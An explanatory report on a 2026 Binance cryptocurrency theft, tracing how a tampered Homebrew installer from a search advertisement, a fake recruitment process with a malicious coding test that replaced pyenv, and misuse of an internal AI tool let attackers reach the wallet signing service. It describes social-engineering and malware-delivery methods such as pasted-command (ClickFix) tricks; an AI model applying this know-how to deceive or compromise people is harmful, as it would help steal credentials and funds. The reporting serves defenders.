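# How a Malicious Download and a Fake Job Interview Led to the $6.3 Billion Binance Theft of October 2026

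## What happened, and how Binance's wallets and computers fit together

On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.34 billion in XRP, bitcoin, ether and other cryptocurrencies from the wallets of Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in a little under four hours. *Initial Findings and Response Update* (Binance, 2026), a preliminary account published five days later, dates the start of the intrusion to June, when an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a widely used program for installing developer software on Macs. In September, people posing as recruiters got a second engineer to download malware onto his work computer. On 20 October, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools from that computer to take over the machines of the first engineer and a third, who wrote wallet software. On 29 October, they signed in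 to the third engineer's computer and started the theft. The US government blames a North Korean hacking group it calls TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies involvement, according to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026).

Binance calls the three employees Engineer A, Engineer B and Engineer C, in the order they appear. Everything in this timeline before the first transfer relies on Binance's account.

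| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | Engineer A downloads a tampered copy of Homebrew. Binance notices, replaces the computer and changes the credentials. |
| September | Fake recruiters interview Engineer B, who downloads an "assignment" containing malware. |
| 20 October | The attackers use an internal AI tool to get from Engineer B's computer to those of Engineers A and C. |
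| 29 October, 17:15 to 19:56 | The attackers sign in to Engineer C's computer and use credentials stolen from Engineer A to start their own software on Binance's servers. |
| 29 October, 20:05 | The first stolen coins leave Binance's wallets. |
| 29 October, 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer becomes final. |
| 30 October, 00:10 | Binance cancels the permission that the attackers had given themselves over one wallet. |
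| 30 October | Binance publishes its first explanation, which mentions one engineer's laptop. |
| 3 November | Binance publishes its preliminary report on the whole intrusion. |
| 13 November | By this date Binance has replaced all the missing coins with its own funds. |
| 23 November | Binance announces that three outside firms will review its security. |

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the window from 17:15 to 19:56 without a time zone. The times are probably in UTC, since the window would then end nine minutes before the first transfer.

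### Wallets, keys and signatures

An exchange is a company where customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrency. When a customer deposits one bitcoin, it goes to an address that the exchange controls, usually alongside other people's coins, and the exchange credits the customer with one bitcoin in its own database. When two customers trade, the exchange normally only updates the database. Coins move on the blockchain, the public ledger of a cryptocurrency's transfers, when customers deposit or withdraw them, or when the exchange moves its own holdings between addresses.

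The attackers drained a common pool, so they did not have to break into individual customer accounts. Because the money was pooled, Binance also had to decide who bore the loss. The company said at once that it would cover all of it.

Each address on a blockchain has a private key, which is a very large secret number. To send coins, software combines the private key with the details of the transfer (how much, and to which address) to compute a digital signature. Anyone can check the signature against a matching public key, but deriving the private key from the public key would take an impractical amount of computing. The computers that run the blockchain check the signature and record the transfer if the signature is valid and the coins are there. They don't check whether the owner wanted the transfer, and no bank can reverse it afterwards. The issuers of some tokens can freeze them at the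 address that received them, and such freezes were part of how Binance and its partners stopped about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets from moving further.

A hot wallet is connected to the internet. Software signs its transfers automatically, so customers can withdraw in minutes at any hour. A cold wallet keeps its keys on equipment with no network connection, and somebody has to take a deliberate step, often a physical one, before coins can leave it. Cold storage is slow but much safer, so exchanges usually try to keep only their working cash in hot wallets. Because Binance is very large, its working cash was also very large, and all of the $6.34 billion the attackers stole came from hot wallets.

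The obvious way to rob a hot wallet is to steal its private key. Binance had made that difficult. According to Binance, the hot wallet at the centre of the later transfers used multi-party computation (MPC), a technique that splits the power to sign among several machines. Each machine holds one share of the secret. Together they can compute a valid signature without ever assembling the complete key in one place, so a thief who breaks into one machine comes away with a fragment that cannot sign anything. (The same design slowed Binance down that night, because its staff had no single key with which to sign an emergency transaction either.)

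But a wallet that pays out thousands of withdrawals needs a way for other software to request signatures. At Binance, these requests go to the signing service, the internal system that authorises transactions from the company's wallets. In an ordinary withdrawal at an exchange, one system first checks that the customer has the money and that the request breaks no rules. It then passes the transaction on for signing, and the signed transaction goes out to the blockchain. The attackers bypassed these checks by getting unauthorised access to the signing service and sending it transactions from outside the normal withdrawal process.

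The statement that no private key was stolen is less reassuring than it sounds, because a key that stays in its vault protects the money only as well as the controls on who may ask for a signature. A firm might keep its cheque-signing machine in a vault, with a slot in the wall through which the accounts department feeds approved cheques. However secure the vault is, someone who gets into the accounts department and reaches the slot can have any cheque signed, and the bank will honour it because the signature is genuine.

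### From an engineer's laptop to the signing service

Four pieces of ordinary company computing connect an engineer's laptop to that slot in the wall.

The story starts with a package manager, a program that downloads and installs other software, along with whatever that software needs to run, on a single instruction. Muncaster describes Homebrew as a third-party package manager for macOS, the operating system of Apple's Mac computers. Because Apple does not supply Homebrew, an engineer with a new Mac has to find it, and Engineer A found the tampered copy by clicking on a malicious search advertisement. An installer of this kind normally downloads and runs further code with the permission of the person who started it, so a tampered installer can do the same without seeming unusual to the engineer.

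Endpoint protection, the security software on each employee's computer, is supposed to catch such things. It compares files with known malware and watches running programs for suspicious behaviour, then blocks the program or alerts the security team. It is less reliable against new malware. Binance's staff detected an anomaly after Engineer A's download in June, but in September the endpoint tools on Engineer B's computer missed the malware. Binance calls this malware "zero-day", which normally means defenders had no prior knowledge of it and no ready-made way to recognise it.

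Many companies run software on their servers in containers. A container is a standard bundle that holds a program and everything it depends on, so that any suitable server can start it. A person or tool starting a container has to show permission, typically with a deployment token. This is a long string of characters that works much like a password, except that software stores it and presents it automatically. Unless the company adds further checks, a thief who copies an engineer's token can start containers just as the engineer can.

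Engineer A worked in Wallet DevOps. DevOps, short for "development and operations", is the work of getting the programs that developers write to run reliably on servers, so it is not surprising that this engineer's computer held a deployment token. The token was more useful to the attackers than the computer itself because it let them run their own code in a container on the company's servers. Internal services commonly accept requests from other software on those servers and refuse them from elsewhere. Muncaster quotes Binance as saying that, in the last step, the attackers "deployed a container, and triggered a malicious script to launch the attack".

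### Binance's two accounts

That chain of events, involving three engineers, is Binance's second explanation. Its first, the *Security Incident Update*, is timestamped 02:23 on 30 October. If that time is UTC, Binance published the notice about two and a half hours after the last stolen coins moved. Binance wrote that the incident "may involve a compromised DevOps engineer's laptop", through which an attacker had reached a service container and submitted unauthorised withdrawals. It said it had found no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. It estimated the loss at around $6.3 billion and promised a detailed technical post-mortem once it had completed the investigation and verified the facts.

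The single-laptop account changed the same day. International Business Times' *Binance Saw the Largest Crypto Heist Ever* (2026), published on 30 October, reports that Binance's co-chief executive Richard Teng described a more complex process than the use of one engineer's permissions. By 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probe Covers New Vulnerabilities in Systems and Compromised Computer* (2026), the inquiry covered vulnerabilities in company systems as well as a computer that investigators already knew to be compromised. They had not yet established an entry point or whether any of the vulnerabilities had played a part.

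Three days later, Binance had identified an entry point, three engineers and a campaign that went back to June. Teng now said the theft was not the result of "one mistake or one breach".

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. Engineer A is the only one of the three whom Binance describes as a DevOps engineer, and Engineer A's token started the container. So the 30 October notice was probably right about a step near the end of the attack. It leaves out Engineer B, Engineer C, the AI tool and the June download, either because their role was not yet known or to avoid guessing. The accounts also differ slightly on the container. In the notice, the attacker gained access to one, which suggests it was already running, whereas in the 3 November report the attackers started their own. That could be loose drafting under pressure.

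The vulnerabilities are harder to locate. Binance's 3 November report says the attackers combined fake recruitment interviews, malicious downloads, compromised AI tooling, compromised employee computers and an advanced method of authorising transactions. It does not list a separate flaw in company software, unless the flaw was in the AI tool.

Readers can reasonably question the longer account, because Binance is both the victim and the party whose defences failed. A months-long campaign by state hackers using previously unseen malware reflects better on the company than one employee's carelessness with a laptop. But Binance also admits damaging details that a company concerned only with its image would probably have left vague. It knew about the June download and dealt with it, yet the attackers still learned who worked on its wallets. Its endpoint tools missed the September malware, and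 its staff had to devise a procedure for cutting off the attackers while the money was still leaving.

A better reason for caution is the speed of the investigation. Binance reconstructed more than four months of activity in five days, and Greig notes that the attackers had removed traces of the initial compromise. Some of the links may well change as investigators recover more evidence. Binance calls the report initial and says it will keep some technical details confidential so that other attackers cannot use them.

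### What outsiders can check

The theft is largely a matter of public record. Anyone can look up the amount, time and destination address of each transfer on the blockchains involved, and can confirm, for instance, that 233.46 million XRP left Binance's wallets between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC. The permission that Binance cancelled at 00:10 is also on the Ethereum blockchain. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, followed $6.36 billion in transfers across 10 blockchains, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026). That is within half a per cent of Binance's own figure. Other firms published different estimates, as expected, since the total depends on which prices a firm uses and which transfers it counts.

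The blockchain can't show how the attackers got their signatures, because a signature is equally valid whether it was made with a stolen key or obtained by misusing the signing service. The statement that no key leaked therefore comes from Binance's examination of its own systems. The public record offers at best weak circumstantial support for it. During the theft, the attackers used the signing service to give their own contract lasting rights over a Binance wallet. That makes sense for someone who can get signatures now but expects to lose that access soon, while someone who held the whole key would have had less need to do it.

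There is no public record of the rest. The June download, the interviews, the movement through the AI tool and the copied token would have left traces in Binance's logs, on its employees' computers and perhaps with the recruitment platform. Press coverage adds little evidence. Muncaster and Greig both take the sequence of the intrusion from Binance, so their agreement does not independently confirm it.

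An outside review could change that. On 3 November Binance said that its findings would be subject to further independent review, and Greig reported that it had hired a security company to validate them. On 23 November Binance (2026) announced that it had hired Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains. Mandiant belongs to Google Cloud and has long experience of attacks by states, SlowMist specialises in blockchain security, and Verichains is a Vietnamese cybersecurity company.

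Their task seems to be different, though. iProUP's *Binance contrata a Mandiant, SlowMist y Verichains para otra revisión de seguridad* (2026), an Argentine news report, describes "another" security review, meant to validate Binance's current security infrastructure and assess its readiness for the future. A firm could do both thoroughly, on systems that Binance has rebuilt since the theft, without testing whether Engineer B's interview happened as described.

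No results from the review had come out by 26 November, according to the most recent report on it, Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnamese cybersecurity firm selected to review Binance security after $6.3bn heist* (2026). The article's summary of the break-in still relied on Binance's preliminary findings of 3 November, and Binance had not yet published the full post-mortem it promised on the night of the theft.

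## June 2026: the tampered software download

Binance describes the June download in only three sentences. Engineer A wanted to install "a popular AI coding tool", used a search engine, and ended up with the tampered copy of Homebrew. The other two cover the security team's response and what the attackers had already learned about Engineer A's job and colleagues.

Binance doesn't name the AI coding tool, the search engine or the malware, or say how long the malware ran before anyone noticed. Its wording doesn't make clear whether the engineer searched for the AI tool or for Homebrew. Either is plausible, since developers often use Homebrew to install such tools on a Mac.

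Binance calls the episode a "supply chain attack", which usually means that someone tampered with genuine software before it reached its users, for instance by breaking into the developer's servers. Nothing Binance has published suggests that this happened to Homebrew. Engineer A seems to have installed an imitation from somewhere else, so people who got Homebrew from its real site in June have no reason to worry.

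### Was it an advertisement?

In the usual account, Engineer A clicked on a malicious advertisement. This version appears in Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (2026), published by the news site Futurism, and in Workbrew's *New age (cost) of endpoint supply chain security* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells software for managing Homebrew. AAPL Ch.'s *Binance、約1兆円相当の暗号資産が流出した問題に関し、検索エンジンに表示されたWebサイトから改ざんされたHomebrewをインストールした事が始まりだったと発表。* (2026), from a Japanese Mac site, gives the most detailed reconstruction, in which the fake site was a sponsored link at the top of Google's results, the engineer clicked on it by reflex, and the tampered installer asked for an administrator password.

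Binance's description of the June download mentions neither an advertisement nor Google. Greig, who keeps closer to Binance's wording, doesn't mention an advertisement either, and Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews* says only that the engineer was searching online.

The detail about an advertisement probably comes from a link in Binance's report. The words "tampered Homebrew installation" link to *Malicious Ad for Homebrew Leads to MacSync Stealer* (Duncan, 2026), a diary entry about such an advertisement on the website of the SANS Internet Storm Center, where security analysts post short notes on attacks they have seen. Binance may well have meant that Engineer A fell for the same trick, or it may only have wanted to show readers what a tampered Homebrew looks like. A paid advertisement is the most likely route, but an ordinary search result that attackers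 had pushed up the rankings would also fit Binance's words.

### From a search to stolen files

Duncan came across the advertisement on 30 April 2026, about one or two months before Engineer A's download. It led to a fake Homebrew page that delivered MacSync Stealer and was still working the next day. Microsoft's *Hunting MacSync Stealer infrastructure through behavioral pivots* (2026) describes MacSync as an information stealer for macOS whose operators keep changing its servers. Nobody has said publicly that Engineer A got MacSync. The method varies much less than the malware, and Duncan told a reader that fake Homebrew pages also push other malware, some of which stays active on the computer.

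The attacker begins by placing an advertisement on search terms that developers use. Search engines show advertisements above the ordinary results, so the fake site can immediately appear above the real one. SiliconANGLE's *Fake Codex installer tricks Mac users into pasting malware, Cato finds* (2026) describes how, in August, an advertisement for a fake copy of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, appeared above OpenAI's own listing.

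An attacker may not have to pay for the advertisements. ThreatRoundup's *Fake Claude Code and Homebrew Ads Hand Mac Developers a Malware Command* (2026) summarises research by the security company Cato Networks into fake advertisements for Codex, Homebrew and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The advertisements ran under the names of real businesses unrelated to software, including a nutrition company. Cato suspects the attackers had hijacked those businesses' advertising accounts but can't prove it.

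The advertisement leads to a copy of the real site. In Duncan's case, the copy was on Google Sites, a service that lets anyone build a web page without writing code. Ullrich (2026), who discussed the case on the Internet Storm Center's podcast, thought this was probably why it worked so well. The victim saw a Google advertisement with a Google address under it, then landed on a page at another Google address. Checking the address before clicking would have reassured someone who had learned to do so. Pillar Security's *AI coding tools under fire* describes a variation from February, in which attackers published fake Homebrew guides on Anthropic's domain and bought Google advertisements to promote them. They published the guides through a feature that lets users of Anthropic's chatbot share what they make.

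The fake page has instructions to open Terminal, the Mac program for typing text commands, and paste in a line from the page. Security researchers call this trick ClickFix. *When Trust Becomes the Payload in a Fake Codex ClickFix Campaign* (Osmani and Waizel, 2026) explains that the attackers persuade the victim to take the step that runs the malware.

Asking users to paste a command would be strange for most software, but it is normal for Homebrew, whose genuine site also offers a line to paste. Ullrich noted that a person can read the genuine command, while the fake one is scrambled. An engineer who stopped to look might notice, but people who install software this way every week usually don't stop to look. Hackread's *ClickFix Attack Targets Devs with MacSync Malware via Fake Claude Tools* quotes researchers who thought a similar campaign succeeded because it "does not look suspicious"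 to such users.

Once the victim presses Enter, the command fetches more code from the attackers' server. In Duncan's test, a window popped up to collect the Mac's password. Another asked the user to give Terminal access to Finder, the program that manages files on a Mac. The malware then gathered information from the computer, compressed it into a single file and sent it off.

On a new Mac, the real Homebrew installer also needs an administrator password, which the user enters in the Terminal window. AAPL Ch. says real Homebrew doesn't normally request a password, which is mostly true of everyday use. The pop-up was therefore a weaker clue than it sounds, especially to someone who had installed Homebrew before and expected to type a password at about that point.

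The malware can steal data very quickly. One reader who had fallen for a similar advertisement commented under Duncan's diary that Terminal froze for about a minute after they entered their password. They realised what had happened and forced the program to close, but they could already see some of the data the malware had been sending to the attackers in the temporary files.

### How a pasted command gets past the warnings

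When a web browser downloads an application on a Mac, it marks the file as having come from the internet. The first time somebody opens the file, a part of macOS called Gatekeeper checks whether a developer known to Apple signed it and whether Apple has scanned it for malware. If either check fails, macOS warns the user or refuses to open the file.

A pasted command mostly avoids this check. The browser has downloaded only a web page, so it has no file to mark. macOS treats the command as something the user typed into one of Apple's own programs, and whatever the command then fetches usually arrives without the mark. The user may still have to get through a few pop-ups, but these are often part of installing developer software.

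Apple has tried to close this gap. Since version 26.4, macOS can show a warning when somebody pastes text into Terminal. According to AAPL Ch., the warning is meant for people who don't normally use Terminal or who haven't installed developer tools such as Xcode, Apple's programming software. This is a reasonable compromise, because engineers may paste commands dozens of times a day and would soon learn to click through a warning that appeared every time. But it leaves out most of the people who would want Homebrew. Ullrich said in early May that the warning would probably not appear on many of the Macs where people install such tools.

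Binance hasn't said which version of macOS Engineer A was running. The version probably made little difference, because the new warning was designed for people with much less technical experience than an engineer who maintains servers.

### Binance's response, and what it could not undo

On the evidence available, Binance handled the June incident fairly well. Its staff noticed that something was wrong, which victims of this kind of malware often don't. They replaced the computer instead of trying to clean it, which was sensible because some of these programs are built to survive on an infected Mac. They also rotated the credentials, issuing new passwords, keys and tokens so that any stolen copies would stop working. The attackers still found a useful deployment token on the same engineer's computer in October, but that is a separate problem.

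The response left a gap, because stolen credentials work until someone changes them. Binance doesn't say how long after the download the credentials were changed. But it reports no misuse of Engineer A's access in June, and the attackers probably wouldn't have waited until October if they could have reached the signing service then.

Binance couldn't change the information about its people. Engineer A still worked in Wallet DevOps with the same colleagues. Binance doesn't explain how the attackers learned this, but an engineer's computer holds a lot of such information. Calendar invitations list the people in a meeting, and shared code usually records who made each change. Even a brief theft of files could have identified most of the team.

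Binance employs thousands of people, but presumably very few can access the systems that move customers' coins. A list of those few would help an attacker choose targets. Workbrew and Landymore both present the June information as the opening for the fake job interviews in September, but Binance doesn't claim this. Engineer B's profile on a job-hunting platform mentioned his work at Binance, so a fake recruiter could have found him without the June information. The list would have been more useful on 20 October, when the attackers were already inside and chose to go after the computers of Engineer A and a wallet developer.

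It is also unclear who was behind the June download. This kind of advertisement can catch anyone who searches for the software, and ordinary criminals use the same method. Doyle (2025) reported that Atomic, a similar information stealer for Macs, was sold by subscription for $1,000 a month. The people who robbed Binance may have run the fake Homebrew page themselves or bought Engineer A's data from a criminal who did. The download may also have had nothing to do with the theft, and investigators may have connected the two because both involved the same engineer. Binance treats the download as the first stage of a single campaign, but it hasn't published the evidence for the connection.

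Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts during 2026, some using malware disguised as popular developer tools. In June, one more infected laptop, handled according to procedure, must have looked like a success. With hindsight, it would also have helped to warn everyone on the wallet team that outsiders might now know who they were. Binance doesn't say whether it did.

### Is Google to blame?

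Max Howell, who created Homebrew and later worked at Apple, posted on 3 November that "Google is responsible for the Binance hack." He argued that a search for Homebrew should lead to Homebrew, and that Google could easily have identified the "obvious malware" that people find instead. AAPL Ch. reproduces his post.

Google had plenty of warning about fake Homebrew ads and sites, which had been publicly reported for well over a year before Engineer A's search in June. In January 2025, Doyle reported that the security researcher Ryan Chenkie had found fake Google ads for Homebrew that led to password-stealing malware. AAPL Ch. covered fake Homebrew sites at the top of Google's results that month, and again in March 2026. Duncan's example followed in April.

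This continued afterwards. *Fake Claude Code Installers Spread Through Google Ads* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) described another round in October, and Cato published its findings on the hijacked business accounts on 19 November, more than two weeks after Howell's post. In October, *Analytics engineer phished through Google ad for Google Cloud Console* (Rijo, 2026) reported perhaps the most embarrassing case for Google, in which the attackers copied one of Google's own products, put the copy on Google Sites and advertised it on Google.

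Howell's word "easily" is harder to support, because the attackers go to some trouble to look harmless to Google. Help Net Security's *Fake OpenAI Codex download tricks macOS users into installing malware* reports that one fake Codex page showed a harmless version to anyone who wasn't using a Mac, which Cato said "can mislead analysts and automated scanners". SiliconANGLE notes that the Google Sites page in that campaign contained no malicious code of its own. *Malicious Google Ads Target Mac Users with Fake Codex and Claude Code* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the advertisements Cato found in November ran under verified business names, so checking the advertiser's identity would have turned up a real company.

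Google blocked or removed more than 8 billion advertisements in 2025 and shut about 25 million advertiser accounts, according to MediaPost's *Google Is Not As Safe A Place To Advertise As TV* (2026). If it missed one bad advertisement for every thousand it caught, 8 million would still have got through. This may be why Google can say that it removes nearly all fake advertisements while a study cited by Jaroszewski, in *Fałszywe reklamy w Google. Coś tu się nie zgadza*, found that people in Europe had been shown them up to 100 million times. MediaPost also reports a complaint from VAB, a television advertising trade group, that Google doesn't disclose how long scam advertisements stay up or how many people see them. VAB isn't neutral, but the complaint is fair, because a fake Homebrew advertisement that Google removes after a day counts as a success in its totals even though a day is more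 than enough time to deceive an engineer.

But Google could stop many of these advertisements without detecting the malware. A nutrition company that suddenly offers a Mac download of Claude Code is suspicious before anyone opens the page. Google could let only approved advertisers offer downloads of well-known programs. It would need a little care with a word like "homebrew", which shops also use to sell beer-making kits, but those shops don't need to offer a Mac installer. Howell has a good case that Google could do much more than it does.

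His case that Google is responsible for this theft is much weaker. Binance hasn't said that Engineer A used Google or clicked on an advertisement. Even if both are true, the advertisement explains only one infected laptop, which Binance found and replaced. The attackers still had to deceive another engineer, get from his computer to two more, and reach the signing service, and Google controlled none of the defences at those points.

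Google does not appear to have answered Howell in public. The closest thing to a reply is *6 tips to stay safe online and spot modern advertising scams* (Courington, 2026), which Google published on its blog on 2 December. It gives consumers general advice, such as checking who the advertiser is and using passkeys, a replacement for passwords. Checking the advertiser would help a developer who wondered why a nutrition company was offering a coding tool, but it would help less if the attackers had hijacked a software firm's account.

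### Was it "vibe coding"?

Futurism's headline gives a different cause, saying the theft happened "Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding". Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI system in ordinary language and letting it write the code, often without reading the result closely. People usually worry that the code will contain mistakes nobody notices.

Binance says that one engineer wanted to install an AI coding tool. It doesn't say whether the engineer ever used it, what it was for, or whether the company had approved it, and its report gives no indication that badly written AI code helped the attackers. Landymore's article is a little more careful than its headline, saying that the employee "thought they'd indulge in some vibe coding", but that is still a guess about the engineer's intentions. By the summer of 2026, many careful professional programmers were using these tools,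 including people who read every line of the generated code.

The trap would have worked just as well on an engineer who wanted Homebrew for one of the thousands of programs it installs that have nothing to do with AI. The fake advertisements that Chenkie found in January 2025 were aimed at people looking for Homebrew itself.

The popularity of AI coding may well have led Engineer A to the malicious download, though. Attackers advertise whatever developers are searching for, and in 2026 many were searching for AI coding tools. *Warning for Mac users*, a notice on an Azerbaijani government cybersecurity site, describes Google advertisements that used a fake Claude Code to spread MacSync, the malware in Duncan's diary. AI coding tools also suit this method of attack because their makers often tell people to install them by pasting a command into Terminal. But the harm came from where the engineer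 got the installer, and it would have been the same if the engineer had never used AI to write code.

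## September 2026: the fake recruitment process

After Binance replaced Engineer A's computer in June, the attackers still knew some useful names but apparently had no way into the company. They got one in September, when Engineer B had two interviews with a company that didn't exist and downloaded its coding test onto his work computer.

According to Markovic's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), Engineer B put the interview test on a computer that Binance had issued to him, which was worth far more to a thief than anything he owned. StepSecurity's *The Take-Home Test That Runs on Your Work Laptop*, a blog post from a company that sells security tools for software developers, notes that people usually describe fake interviews as a danger to job seekers. Many of these tests do target the candidate's own passwords and cryptocurrency.

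### The message on the job platform

The first contact came from somebody posing as a project director, on the genuine job-hunting platform where Engineer B's profile mentioned Binance.

A stranger who writes to an engineer's work address about a job looks a little suspicious, and the employer's email filters may block the message. The attackers avoided both problems by using a real job platform, where engineers expect strangers to write about jobs and the employer doesn't see the messages. The title "project director" probably helped too, because engineers ignore most of the many messages they get from recruiters, but a project director sounds like someone with actual work to offer.

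It isn't certain that Engineer B wanted to leave Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, writes that he was looking for a new job, and so does 凤凰网's *币安63亿美元被盗案内幕* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a Reuters story. Binance says only that he had a profile, and plenty of people who are happy in their jobs have one. Reuters may have known more than Binance published, since 凤凰网 credits the malicious search advertisement in June to people familiar with the matter. (That also makes an advertisement a likelier explanation for Engineer A's download than Binance's own wording does.)

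### Did the June download lead to Engineer B?

Binance implies as much without saying so, and a reader naturally concludes that the attackers picked Engineer B from the colleagues exposed in June.

The job titles make this less likely. Binance places Engineer A in Wallet DevOps and calls Engineer C a wallet software engineer, but it calls Engineer B only a "Software Engineer". If he didn't work on wallets, his name may not have been among those exposed in June. *Binance Hack*, a post on the small cryptocurrency blog Onchain Diary, calls Engineer C the "third wallet engineer", which would make Engineer B one too, but nothing in Binance's description of him supports that.

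The attackers' later movements support the same conclusion. They had to get from Engineer B's computer to those of Engineers A and C to reach the wallets, so his own access evidently wasn't enough. If they had been working from a list of wallet staff, they would surely have preferred to interview someone on it. Perhaps they tried and failed, since fake interviews were among the 57 attempts Binance says it stopped in 2026.

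The simplest explanation is that they were approaching Binance engineers wherever they could find them, and Engineer B was the one who answered.

### Two interviews

Binance describes two interview rounds, the first with a supposed human resources (HR) representative and the second with the supposed chief executive. Constantin mentions "several rounds", which is probably loose wording. 蕃新聞's *幣安公布63億美元駭案調查 北韓駭客假面試植入惡意程式、潛伏數月* (2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on CoinDesk's coverage of Binance's press briefing, also describes an HR round followed by one with the chief executive. All of these accounts come from Binance, but Binance has presumably asked Engineer B, so this report uses its figure of two.

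The HR representative interviewed him by live video and shared a social media account containing personal photos and videos. Binance says this was meant to build trust. A careful candidate might have looked the interviewer up, and sharing the account made that seem unnecessary. An attacker can make such an account convincing by copying a real person's pictures or taking over an old account. Nobody has said whose photos these were.

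According to the published accounts, the first interview involved no download. It would still have helped the attackers, because Engineer B had already spent time on the process and met a friendly interviewer before the risky request came.

The second interview took place on what Binance calls "a popular social chat app". Constantin and 凤凰网 both describe it as a video call, which fits Binance's account because most chat apps offer video. The move took the conversation off the job platform, where staff might have received complaints about the fake director and closed the account. It also gave the attackers an easy way to send a link.

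It is normal for the chief executive of a small company to interview engineers personally, though it would be odd at a large one. The role also gave the attackers some authority when they needed it, because near the end of a call that has gone well, few candidates want to argue with the person who decides whether to hire them.

It is not known whether Engineer B looked into the company. A search might not have helped, because a fake employer can be elaborate. According to StepSecurity, AccuraSoftHire, a fake employer that researchers exposed in November, had a careers site and recruiters with identity-verified LinkedIn profiles. Researchers have not linked it to the Binance theft.

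### Were the faces real?

No published account of the interviews seems to mention AI-generated faces or video. The person on screen in the first interview could have been an accomplice showing their own face or someone using software that swaps faces during a call. By 2026 this software was easy to get, so a live conversation was no longer good evidence of whether the face on screen was real.

Constantin mentions security experts' warnings that North Korean groups may be using AI in cryptocurrency thefts, but those warnings are about the groups in general, not these two calls. If both calls were on video, the attackers needed either two people or one person with a good disguise, and a well-staffed group could easily have found two people.

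Much of what is known about the interviews must come from Engineer B and any surviving messages, because Binance had no reason to record an employee's private job interviews. He may well remember the deception as more convincing than it was, as most people in his position would. The basic sequence is still believable because it requires only a few false identities and some patience.

### Why a coding test suits an attacker

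Companies often ask programmers to complete a small project as part of an application, and few candidates find the request strange. The candidate downloads a repository (a folder of code and its history), gets the program running, and fixes a fault or adds a feature.

A coding test needs less disguise than the malicious installer the attackers used in June, which had to look like a familiar one. The candidate expects unfamiliar code from people he has just met, and he can't do the task without running it.

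A candidate who reads the code before running it can still miss the harmful part. A modern program usually depends on packages written by other people, sometimes hundreds of them, and the setup step downloads these and may run small programs that come with them. Almost nobody reads all of this. The harmful part can be in one of the packages or in a configuration file, while the code the candidate is supposed to work on is harmless. It can even run when the candidate opens the folder, because some project files make a code editor run something immediately. StepSecurity advises companies to search their developers' computers for such files.

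The secrecy of job hunting helps the attacker even more. A Binance engineer who receives a suspicious file from a supplier can ask the security team to check it. If the same file comes from a possible new employer, asking means revealing that he is thinking of leaving. Binance's security staff had already dealt with fake interviews that year and would have been the best people to consult, but a candidate would have been especially reluctant to tell them. The same embarrassment can stop him from reporting it if his computer behaves strangely afterwards.

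Refusing is risky too, since the candidate may lose the job. A sensible middle course is to run the test on a spare computer or in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the code away from everything else. A real employer should not object. Engineer B worked at the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange and could reasonably have thought of this. But he had to think of it while trying to impress a prospective employer, and whenever an engineer did take this precaution, the attackers could move on to another.

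### Why was it on his work computer?

This detail of the process did the most damage. If Engineer B had used his own computer, the attackers might have found some saved work passwords, but they would probably have had a much harder time getting into Binance.

In the passage that Muncaster quotes, Binance says that Engineer B "was instructed to download" the assignment "onto his work computer". This could mean that the fake chief executive asked him to use that computer, or only that he happened to use it. The attackers had good reason to want him to use it, and they could have got him to do so without mentioning it. If he was taking the call on his work laptop, they only had to ask him to start straight away. The laptop would also have had a programmer's usual tools on it, so he wouldn't have needed to install them.

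Tyler Reguly, a research director at the security company Fortra, told Muncaster that nobody should be surprised when employees interview for other jobs on company time. He is right that employers should plan for this, although Binance hasn't said these interviews happened during working hours.

Sources also differ on whether the download came during or after the second interview. Constantin and 凤凰网 say it came after, whereas Binance says the instruction came near the end of the call. Binance's version is more precise, and both accounts can be true if Engineer B got his instructions on the call and ran the code afterwards. If he ran it during the call, he had less time to think, and the fake executive could explain away any warning that appeared.

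The malware came as a coding test. Binance calls this download an "assignment", Constantin calls it a coding test, and Markovic calls it part of an assessment. The test was separate from the AI coding tool that Engineer A wanted to install in June.

### What the assignment did

The repository contained malicious code that ran during setup, so the attack could work even if Engineer B never started the test. To him, the setup probably looked like that of any other project.

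The code then replaced a real tool on his computer with a malicious copy. Markovic identifies the tool as pyenv, a program that lets developers switch between versions of the Python programming language. The malicious copy started a shell, a program that carries out text commands, and connected to a server the attackers controlled. Such a connection lets attackers send commands to a computer and receive the results.

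Pyenv was a clever choice because a developer who works with Python may run it many times a day without thinking about it, and each time he would start the malware again. An attacker who installs a new program has to find a way to start it, and security software closely monitors the usual methods. Here the attacker could rely on a program that the computer's owner already trusted and used.

The tool was in the folder where Homebrew keeps the software it installs. Engineer B seems to have had a genuine copy of Homebrew, not the tampered one from June, and the assignment altered something that Homebrew had put there. On recent Macs, the person who installed Homebrew can normally change the files in that folder without an administrator password, and so can any program that person runs. The attackers may therefore not have needed the password prompt that fake Homebrew installers use.

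Binance has not described the traces that the attackers removed afterwards. They probably included the files used to replace the tool, because with those gone, someone inspecting the computer would have seen a tool with the right name in the right place.

It is also unclear exactly what the attackers could reach from the computer. Malware that runs under an employee's account can usually read that employee's files and often use the services he is signed in to. StepSecurity sensibly tells companies to treat every credential on such a machine as stolen. Binance could do this in June because its staff noticed the infection, but they didn't notice the one in September.

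### What the failure of endpoint protection shows

Markovic quotes Binance as admitting that its endpoint protection did not detect the malware "at the time". Binance says this was because the malware hid its purpose and took steps to avoid detection.

Binance's term "zero-day" makes the malware sound more impressive than it needs to, because specialists mostly use the term for a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. Such flaws can be very expensive to find or buy. Binance describes no such flaw on Engineer B's computer, and the attackers didn't need one, because he ran their code himself. Malware can be new to security software just because somebody has rewritten an old program until it no longer matches the known version, which takes some skill, but much less than finding an unknown flaw. Binance doesn't appear to have released a sample, so outsiders can't tell how advanced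 this malware was.

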